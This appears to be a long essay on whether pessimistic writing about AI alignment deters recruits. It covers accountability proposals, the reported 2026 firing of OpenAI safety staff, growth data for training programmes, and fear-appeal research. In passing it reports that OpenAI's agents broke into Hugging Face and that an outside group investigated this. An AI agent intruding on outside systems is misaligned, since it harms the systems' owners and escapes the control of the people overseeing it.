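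Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI by Paul Christiano from while Christiano worked there. Most people don't criticize their employer in public, and Ngo says he did no better himself. But he points out that the silence misleads outsiders. If people trust a company because a thoughtful researcher works there and hasn't complained, they need to know whether that researcher would ever complain.

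A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff said that from 2018 the staff reviewed everything researchers said publicly and discouraged anything controversial. When researchers were asked about the risk of extinction, the staff guided them to reply that such alarmism came from science fiction. Loosening the rule took months of internal argument. The former employee, who was still too cautious to say much more, said the resistance came mostly from middle managers who didn't think powerful AI was near.

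Ngo proposes public accountability without a central body to judge people. He wants influential people to write honest accounts of what they did, what happened, and what they should have done, so that readers can decide whom to work for and whom to fund. He gives Christiano some credit for writing about RLHF, though he finds the result defensive, and says that almost none of the field's other leading figures, including Yudkowsky, have done the same. He also wants people to state in advance which beliefs a major decision depends on, and to admit publicly if those beliefs turn out to be false. Ngo argues that if Amodei had publicly explained an intention not to push the frontier of AI capabilities, Anthropic's staff would have found it easier to object when the company began to do so.

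Ngo's pessimism differs from Yudkowsky's. He thinks "Death With Dignity" was a step in the right direction but focused too much on whether the field would solve alignment and too little on how ambition and fear had corrupted it. An account of how good people went wrong at OpenAI might help a recruit avoid their mistakes, whereas a forecast of failure gives the recruit nothing to do differently.

Public accusations can also be wrong. Ngo wrote that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even a scaling laws paper that helped alert academics to the possibility of powerful AI. He later withdrew the claim when readers produced more evidence. The correction shows why such charges are better made openly, where others can answer them, but readers who saw only the original claim won't know that Ngo withdrew it.

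### No reward for refusing

Jan Kulveit, who works with the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, thinks Ngo underestimates how hard his advice is to follow. At a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed why language models were poor at long tasks and how to improve them, for example by giving them room to write out their thoughts. These looked like easy ways to make AI more capable, so the group published nothing and went back to theory. Kulveit says the group got almost no credit for this. It had trouble keeping staff and raising money, though it might have become famous and rich if it had pursued the ideas.

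Kulveit sees the same problem with Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo praises for integrity. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI, left on principle, and used the resulting attention to warn people. Someone with even better judgement might never have joined, but then few people would have listened to them.

Wentworth replied that he could probably earn ten times as much by working on capabilities, but that he would rather not die. Kulveit accepted that a few people could think this way, but argued that most people who face such a choice never consciously decide to endanger everyone for money. Instead, their beliefs shift until the profitable job seems harmless or even helpful, and intelligent people come up with more convincing justifications. Kulveit would rather change the rewards than rely on people to make sacrifices.

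Ngo answered that a community that credits people for turning down harmful work will achieve more in the long run, even if it stays small. He mainly hoped to influence a few leaders. He also conceded that it is easier for him to recommend integrity because his own money and prestige came partly from OpenAI.

It is difficult to give people credit for holding back ideas, because anyone can claim to have held back a brilliant one. One reader suggested publishing a hash, a short code computed from a document, so that people could later prove they had written the idea down. Another reader had considered this but decided that a good write-up would take too much work for an idea they did not intend to use. A third suggestion was to keep better track of the harm people do, since harm at least leaves evidence.

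Kulveit's point also applies to harsh critics. Ngo is free to offend AI companies, and Wentworth doesn't need a job at one. A graduate student who depends on a grant from the people they would criticize is in a weaker position, even if the student sees the problem more clearly. A ban would relieve some of this pressure, since companies would have fewer lucrative capabilities jobs to offer. But if a single government agency funded most alignment research, researchers might be afraid to criticize the agency instead.

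### People who say that alignment is impossible

Some people believe that the field punishes anyone who is too pessimistic. In *When the Alarm Bell Is Silenced*, the pseudonymous writer funnyfranco (2025) complains that AI safety researchers welcome only "managed pessimism". In funnyfranco's view, people can say that alignment is hard, that time is short, and that humanity might not survive, but those who say that alignment is unsolvable and that it is already too late are ignored and treated as defeatists or cranks.

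The explanation resembles Wentworth's model. People get paid for partial solutions and small experiments, not for announcing that the problem is hopeless. Researchers hedge when they privately expect to fail, because they have colleagues, reputations and careers that depend on the problem being solvable. funnyfranco, an outsider with no such career to lose, reports that strangers online have responded to the argument by telling them to kill themselves.

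The abuse is inexcusable, but the essay is weak evidence of shunning by the field. By the writer's own account, the strangers were not safety researchers. Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum voted the essay down to −5, but they may have disliked its arguments more than its conclusion. Yudkowsky told the same community that the chance of survival was about 0%, and hundreds of people replied. Perhaps only a famous person can say this without being shunned, which would still be unfair. The writer also calls humanity's chances "slim" rather than nonexistent and asks for urgent action, much like the researchers the essay criticizes.

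Still, the field has a reason to listen to careful arguments for impossibility. If alignment is impossible, no amount of research will make superintelligence safe, and safety depends on making a ban last. A government considering lifting a ban would need to hear from people who believed alignment was impossible, and it might not if they had all left the field or learned to keep quiet.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

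People who work inside AI companies can risk more than forum votes by speaking candidly. At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, they wrote that the handling of their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and to work with outside experts as they used to.

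Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside group investigating how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak said the company told him, in person and not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said the company's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

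Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning people can follow what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. The letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything and kept his managers informed. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes him as saying he believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term corporate interests.

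OpenAI denied this. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific violations. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also denied abandoning its safety commitments.

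Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. The case also differs from Wentworth's and Ngo's, because nobody says that OpenAI dismissed the three for writing a gloomy essay. But the remaining employees' willingness to speak depends on what they believe, and they may become cautious even if every dismissal was justified. Korbak and colleagues argue that if conduct that was normal in September can get people dismissed in October, everyone has to guess what is allowed. Their evidence that colleagues are afraid is their own impression, though they know those colleagues well. Speaking up was common before the dismissals. By their count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July.

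Similar complaints about OpenAI go back at least two years. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence. He also said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. That year, current and former employees of several leading AI companies signed an open letter, printed by VentureBeat, calling for a right to warn the public.

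The dismissals could affect recruitment more than any essay. A gifted person who reads Wentworth and disagrees can still take a safety job, but it is harder to take a job in which honest criticism might end your career. The people most put off are likely to be those who would have spoken up.

### Criticism that a newcomer can use

The best way to be candid without driving people away is probably to name the error and the open problem together. Wentworth's story about Carol comes close to doing this. The claim that "most researchers are looking under the streetlight" gives a student nothing to work on. A critic could instead write that a method relies on sensors that a capable AI could tamper with, and ask how anyone could train an AI without accurate feedback from those sensors. This criticism is just as damaging to the method, but it also gives the student a problem they might solve.

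Critics can also write about the work without guessing at people's motives. Sam Marks, the Anthropic researcher who debated Ngo, tries to write publicly only about questions he has expertise in, and avoids denouncing or cheering for groups. When Ngo in effect told him that his career might be making the world worse, Marks asked for more analysis, and the two later agreed to meet. Marks is senior and secure, so we can't infer from his good humour how a student would have reacted. But he could engage because Ngo gave reasons and described particular decisions.

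Ngo's confession about his vote against Shimi's post is useful for the same reason. When critics describe their own mistakes, newcomers see that people can be wrong and stay in the field. Wentworth's remark about grown-ups suggests the opposite, and he could cut it without weakening his argument.

Funders could pay Alice to write up what she learned. A clear explanation of why she made no progress would save the next person months, and she would have something to show for her grant. This would reduce the advantage that Wentworth thinks easy problems have, and it would make admitting failure an ordinary part of research.

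Companies also need clear rules. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations and to reaffirm publicly that staff can raise concerns inside and outside the company. Written rules would also protect legitimate secrets, since employees who know what they may not share are less likely to reveal it by accident.

Critics can't always attach an open problem to their criticism. TsviBT, for example, thinks that nobody has managed to state the most important problems. A critic with this view can still identify an assumption behind a past attempt and explain why it was wrong. People who think alignment is impossible can state their claim precisely enough for someone to prove or refute it. A proof would be one of the most valuable results the field could produce, because governments would then know that a ban on superintelligence must never end.

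## What the evidence shows about pessimism and recruitment

Nobody appears to have measured directly whether pessimistic writing about alignment changes who joins the field. The closest research consists of surveys of people who have already joined, about what brought them in. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* looked for lessons for recruiters in data such as people's level of experience, and one reader offered the results of another survey, in which 70 people explained "what converted you". Surveys like these leave out people who read the same arguments and chose other work.

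All the evidence so far on whether pessimistic writing deters recruits is indirect, but a direct test would be feasible. Researchers could randomly assign mathematics students to read either a harsh or a mild account of the field, then count how many applied to a training programme over the following year. If 5% of the mild group and 4% of the harsh group applied, the study would need about 6,700 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the harsh account halved applications, about 900 in each group would be enough.

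### Growth after the gloomy texts

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety, a category slightly wider than alignment research, and another 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. Its author looked at the team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications of about 70 technical organisations and made an intuitive guess at the number for each.

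Applications to training programmes have grown faster. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months, received 2,203 applications for summer 2026, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* It received 461 for summer 2023, according to Longterm Wiki, a less reliable source.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Average growth per year |
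|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety staff | 300 (2022) | 600 (2025) | 26% |
| Non-technical AI safety staff | 100 (2022) | 500 (2025) | 71% |
| Applications to MATS | 461 (summer 2023) | 2,203 (summer 2026) | 68% |

The last figure agrees well with *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* (2025), in which Kidd, of MATS, put the growth in applications at 70% a year. He also passed on a report that applications to BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, were multiplying by 4.7 each year.

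This growth happened while the best-known pessimistic texts were coming out. Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" appeared in April 2022, MIRI's announcement that the field would probably fail appeared in January 2024, Wentworth's postmortem in December 2024, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. These numbers show no collapse in recruitment.

The table rules out very little, because ChatGPT came out eight months after "Death With Dignity" and brought AI worldwide attention, followed by money and jobs. The table would look the same if pessimism had cut the technical field's growth from 40% a year to 26%.

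A forecast gives a slightly better comparison. The trend that the same author fitted in 2022 predicted 484 technical staff in 2025, and the new count is about 25% higher. But the new count includes organisations that the old one missed. The author also assumes that every organisation has always had its present staff, so Google DeepMind is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. One reader noticed that the author keeps revising past figures upwards and suggested that the current one might be 50% to 100% too low, which would put the true number between 900 and 1,200. Errors this large would hide any effect of a pessimistic essay on recruitment.

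Another reader estimated that the number of capabilities researchers is growing by 30% to 40% a year. If so, alignment is attracting more people every year but a shrinking share of AI talent.

### Plenty of applicants, few places

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022. In summer 2026 it made 126 offers, to 5.7% of applicants. If a gloomy essay had kept 500 people from applying that summer, MATS could still have filled every place many times over. Their absence would have mattered only if they included some of the best candidates.

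Kidd (2025) says in *AI safety undervalues founders* that fellowship applications are growing 1.8-fold a year but the number of people doing the research is growing only 1.25-fold. So something other than a lack of interest is holding the field back. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed what the field's employers need, thinks the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers and people who can judge grant applications. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to graduate from research programmes in 2026, three to four times the number of technical staff in the 2025 count.

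This narrows the case against harsh writing mainly to its effect on established scientists. Losing beginners of ordinary promise does the field little harm, because it already turns most of them away. A professor who might have supervised ten people is hard to replace, and established scientists are also the readers most likely to object to the tone. No programme's application figures measure how many of these scientists stayed away.

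Applications are also a poor measure of enthusiasm for alignment. MATS offers a $19,200 stipend and free housing and food, which would appeal to many graduates in a bad job market, whatever they thought of the field.

The field's conceptual side is in worse shape than the totals suggest. Only eight of the 604 technical staff in the 2025 count work at organisations it classes under agent foundations. MIRI's technical team of ten used to be the largest group, but the count lists it as closed in 2024. MIRI also appears among the non-technical organisations, with five people doing advocacy. This is the one clear case in the data of pessimism reducing the number of alignment researchers, and it affected people who were already in the field and believed their own forecast.

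Newcomers do not seem to avoid theory. Nearly a third of MATS applicants in summer 2026 (687 people) chose the theory track, although they could choose several. Thirty-six of them got offers. Perhaps few of the 687 were good enough, or too few theorists were left to supervise them.

### What alignment researchers believe

Most people in the field share the critics' low opinion of its progress. In 2024 the technology company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and reported the results in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. Respondents generally did not think current research was on track to solve alignment before artificial general intelligence arrived, or that it covered the plausible approaches well. AE Studio now says that fewer than one in ten believe today's methods will be enough.

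About 60% of those researchers had worked on alignment for less than two years, so they had joined around the time of "Death With Dignity" or later. It seems people can think the field is failing and still join it. Leaders are pessimistic too. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on threats to human survival gave a median estimate of a 25% chance that humanity will be extinct or permanently disempowered by 2100.

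These surveys missed anyone whom pessimism had already driven out of the field. AE Studio also recruited nearly all its respondents through LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where most of the pessimistic texts appeared, so people who find those sites depressing would be less likely to see the invitation. The company works on neglected approaches to alignment, so it benefits from the finding that the usual ones are inadequate.

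One of its results bears on the fear of scorn. Alignment researchers overestimated how much their colleagues value high intelligence, and people in the wider effective altruism movement did so by a factor of about 2.5. They underestimated how much others care about hard work and cooperation. The student who thought the community treats research ability as fixed had noticed something real, but part of it may be members' mistaken beliefs about one another. A recruit who feels too stupid for alignment may be trying to meet a standard that fewer people hold than the recruit thinks.

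Optimism can make people leave, too. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a safety job in December 2025, seeing "no point" in more speculative alignment work because current strategies would probably suffice. The following month David Dalrymple, a programme director at ARIA, lowered an estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a reason to stay, saying that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because their models aren't really superhuman yet.

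More optimistic writing about alignment would not necessarily keep more people in the field. People have the most reason to work on alignment if they think it is unsolved but solvable, and writing can convince them that it is either impossible or already solved. Nobody has counted how many people leave for each reason.

### Why other AI researchers stay out

In February and March 2022, just before "Death With Dignity" was published, an interviewer talked to 97 machine learning researchers about advanced AI. The interviewer found 92 of them through papers they had submitted to two leading conferences. The interviewer asked 55 of the 97 whether they might work on alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive.

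Those who weren't interested gave mostly practical reasons. They had other priorities and skills, wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems, or thought they were too far from the front of the field to be useful. Despair and dislike of the alignment community were not among the common answers.

Only 41% of the interviewees had heard of AI alignment. Thirty of those who had not still accepted the basic argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that this is dangerous. In a follow-up five or six months later, 51% of participants said the conversation had changed their beliefs in a lasting way, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

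*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found a similar pattern among AI experts. Those least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with basic AI safety ideas. This is only a correlation. People who aren't worried have little reason to read about safety, and reading about it may make people worry.

Both studies suggest that, at least among professional AI researchers, ignorance kept more recruits out of the field than pessimism did. But the interviews took place before ChatGPT, and the interviewer was less likely to ask about alignment work when a person had already dismissed the danger. Few people will tell a friendly interviewer that they find a community insufferable. Researchers who have never heard of alignment cannot have read Yudkowsky, so the interviews provide little evidence about how his writing affects mathematicians in 2026 who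 have read it.

### What training programmes can show

Field-builders have collected more data than anyone else on how people enter alignment. The most encouraging data comes from a recent assessment of ML4Good, which runs week-long bootcamps. About 186 of the 340 alumni it covered, or 55%, now work in AI safety. Participants estimated that about half of this work would not be happening without the bootcamp, which implies a cost of about £9,000 for each additional full-time worker. Alumni have also started at least 12 local groups, including one in Buenos Aires that grew from no members in July 2024 to more than 350.

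If a one-week bootcamp can do this, a person's decision to enter the field must be fairly easy to influence, and an essay could plausibly influence it too. But people who apply to an AI safety bootcamp are already interested, and they may give it too much credit. If only a fifth of the work depended on the bootcamp, the cost would be £22,500 per person, which is still cheap.

A follow-up of 342 people who took an introductory course in 2022 better separates those who already wanted to enter the field from those who did not. It found 123 working roughly full-time on AI safety, up from 18 at the start of the course. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had already wanted to enter the field and had tentative plans, while 20 had shown no such interest when they applied. Those 20 are the clearest conversions, about 6% of the class, and the organisers believe that most of them would otherwise be doing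 something else.

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, examined 17 training programmes and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. Thomas-Walters reports that such programmes have received at least $70 million. MATS, one of the more open programmes, says that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in the field. In an earlier alumni survey, 10% said MATS had brought forward a publication by more than six months. But fewer than half of its alumni answered that survey, and the 30% who said they would have taken part without any stipend were probably keen enough to enter the field without MATS.

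Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who narrowly got into a programme with those who were narrowly rejected. The two groups should be almost equally able, so any later difference between them is probably due to the programme. Programmes already have applicants' scores, and whether somebody works at a safety organisation is usually public. Most programmes are too small to do this alone and would have to pool their data.

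The same data would also show the effect of discouragement, since rejected applicants are bluntly told they aren't good enough. One precedent Thomas-Walters cites is a 2018 study of Dutch research grants by Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt. Young scientists who scored just above the cut-off received more than twice as much funding over the next eight years as those who scored just below it, partly because those who missed out stopped applying for other grants, even though they were as good as the winners. This is better evidence than testimony that a field can lose able people to discouragement, although losing a grant is more personal than reading that a whole field is failing.

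Senior people also cannot reliably tell whom to discourage. Thomas-Walters reports that the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan collected one senior researcher's early and later ratings of 60 junior colleagues. The average barely moved, but individual ratings typically changed by more than a point on a ten-point scale. The two who turned out best had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average", so telling the bottom half to leave would have lost one of them.

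More recruits are not always better. In a comment on *AI safety undervalues founders*, someone who helped MIRI recruit at workshops from 2018 to 2020 described the clearest effect they had on anyone. The person had seemed uninterested in AI safety, decided during the workshop to work on it, and a few months later left a job outside machine learning to do capabilities research at OpenAI. The recruiter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm.

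In the same discussion, a critic said that the quality of MATS fellows had fallen steadily and that half of them could not explain by the end of the program why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd answered that mentors' ratings, coding scores and job placements had all improved. Someone who had attended two cohorts, two years apart, thought the later one was slightly weaker overall, with fewer very impressive people but also fewer very incompetent ones. The critic and Kidd may both be right, because the critic was judging understanding of the danger and Kidd was judging mostly technical skill. Pessimistic writing might put off a good engineer who just wants an interesting job but attract someone who has thought hard about extinction.

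### What readers say

The most direct testimony comes from the comments on "Death With Dignity". One reader wrote that the post, together with a report whose alignment strategy seemed unworkable, had "finally convinced me to try to solve alignment". This reader was motivated by learning that the experts could not be relied on, and planned to spend four days thinking about the problem later that month. After that it would probably be a hobby, because the reader lived in Europe and knew of no organisations there. A second reader had also decided not to leave the problem to the experts, and found the post far from demotivating.

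These two cases are limited evidence. Nobody reported whether either reader was still working on alignment a year later. If the first reader did give up, the lack of an employer may have been a bigger reason than anything Yudkowsky wrote.

The negative testimony is mostly second-hand. People predicted that the post would demoralise others or harm them psychologically, and several worried about public relations. One described somebody with "enormous cultural influence" who had been interested in the rationalist community, the online movement around LessWrong, until a Google researcher said it had links to the far right. The community lost that ally because of a political rumour, not pessimistic writing. Another commenter thought that the people who actively disliked Yudkowsky were mainly those already set on building AI, who disliked being told to stop.

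Comment sections make pessimistic writing look less discouraging than it is, because readers who give up on the subject have no reason to stay and say so. Later evidence from MATS has the same flaw. A fellow in one 2025 cohort polled the others about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a significant minority seemed to have ordered it before publication. So a bleak title doesn't repel everyone who could get into a selective programme, but the poll couldn't include people who had been put off joining.

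### Experiments with frightening messages

Psychologists have spent decades testing fear appeals, messages that try to change what people do by frightening them. Most concern health, such as a leaflet about lung cancer that urges people to stop smoking. According to the leading theory, frightened people act if they think they can do something about the danger. Otherwise they deal with the fear itself, by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated. On this theory, "Death With Dignity" is close to the worst possible message, since it combines an extreme threat with very little hope of averting it.

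The largest meta-analysis only partly supports the theory. *Appealing to Fear* (Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people. Fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, which means that about 61% of the people who saw one scored above the comparison group's average. The effect was 0.43 when the message also told people that they could do something effective, and 0.21 when it didn't. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which fear appeals backfired.

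*Threatening communication*, a smaller analysis by Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok (2013), included only experiments that varied both the threat and people's ability to respond to it, and that measured what people did. Six studies met these much stricter criteria. A stronger threat changed behaviour only when people felt able to respond, and then by 0.31 standard deviations. Six studies are not many, but they measured the outcome that matters most here, because intending to work on alignment doesn't help the field unless people go on to do it.

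Climate researchers have tested the effects of gloomy messages more directly. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A gloomy text meant to cause negative emotions raised people's willingness to share information about climate change by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. Participants could also have real trees planted by completing tedious number puzzles. None of the interventions increased the number of trees planted, and several, including the gloomy text, reduced it.

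This looks much like what critics of pessimistic alignment writing fear, with many people passing on the bad news and fewer doing any work. It also fits what MIRI now wants, because a campaign for a treaty needs people to spread the message and can manage with few of them doing anything difficult. Alignment research, however, needs a small number of people to do very difficult work for years.

The finding about hope probably carries over to alignment, because people in any field are more likely to act if they think it will help. But the health experiments differ from the alignment case in several ways. The action they recommend usually works, and readers of a leaflet that omits this aren't told otherwise, whereas Yudkowsky told readers that the effort would almost certainly fail. The experiments rarely test the effect of despair, because no ethical health researcher would tell smokers that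 quitting is pointless. Fear appeals also work better for something people do once, like getting vaccinated, than for something they have to keep doing, and a research career is an extreme case of the latter.

These experiments also measure average effects on ordinary people over minutes or weeks, but alignment may depend on a few very unusual people. If a text discourages 99 readers out of 100 and leads the last one to work on the problem for 20 years, an experiment would show a negative average effect even though the field might have gained its most important researcher.

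### When harsh writing pays

Harsh writing recruits more useful people than gentle writing only if it raises the share of entrants who do useful work by a larger factor than it cuts their number. For example, using invented numbers, if gentle writing brings in 100 people and 10% do useful work, it yields ten useful people. If harsh writing brings in only 60, more than 16.7% of them would have to do useful work to exceed that total.

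Some entrants do harm, like the recruit who left to build more capable models. If 5% of entrants each undo the work of one useful person, gentle writing yields a net gain of only five useful people. Harsh writing then matches that gain if 13.3% of its 60 entrants are useful, because deterring people now loses less useful work on average. If harmful entrants were as common as useful ones, the field would gain nothing from recruiting, and harsh writing could hardly make things worse.

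But harsh writing may keep out the wrong people, since those who take warnings seriously are probably less likely to do harm than those who dismiss them. If the harmful share among the 60 rises to 10%, the break-even point rises to 18.3%, which is worse for harsh writing than if no entrants were harmful.

A long ban changes the figures again, because capabilities research does much less damage while nobody is allowed to train a stronger model. The ban might cut the harm from each bad entrant by four-fifths. It would also give slow starters time to become good, so the last row of the table assumes that another 10% of entrants in both groups learn to do useful work during the ban.

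| Situation | Net useful people from 100 entrants under gentle writing | Share of the 60 entrants under harsh writing who must be useful from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody does harm | 10 | 16.7% |
| 5% do harm in both groups | 5 | 13.3% |
| 5% do harm under gentle writing, 10% under harsh | 5 | 18.3% |
| 5% do harm in both groups, and a ban cuts the harm by four-fifths | 9 | 16.0% |
| The same, and the ban lasts long enough for another 10% in each group to become useful | 19 | 22.7% |

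Harsh writing that drives people away from alignment research is much harder to justify under a long ban on capabilities work. Without a ban, the field is in a hurry and can only use recruits who are ready now, but with decades available it can also use people who need five years of study first. Those who need the study are also the most likely to believe it when they read that they aren't good enough.

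The model's result is different if harsh writing changes what people work on. Suppose that 10% of entrants in both groups do quick, useful work and, for simplicity, that nobody does harm. Another 2% of the 100 people who enter under gentle writing choose slow, difficult problems. Of the 60 who enter under harsh writing, another 12% do, because the critics have persuaded them that the easy problems don't matter. If dangerous AI arrives in three years, none of the slow work gets finished, so gentle writing yields ten useful people and harsh writing six. If a ban lasts 30 years and all the slow work succeeds, harsh writing yields about 13 and gentle writing 12.

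Wentworth is hoping for something like the second result. The ratings Chan collected suggest that discouragement is a bad way to raise the useful share, since even a senior researcher who knew the people could not pick out the best. Redirecting people looks more promising, but a critic can only do it by saying which problem they should work on instead, and a forecast of doom doesn't include that.
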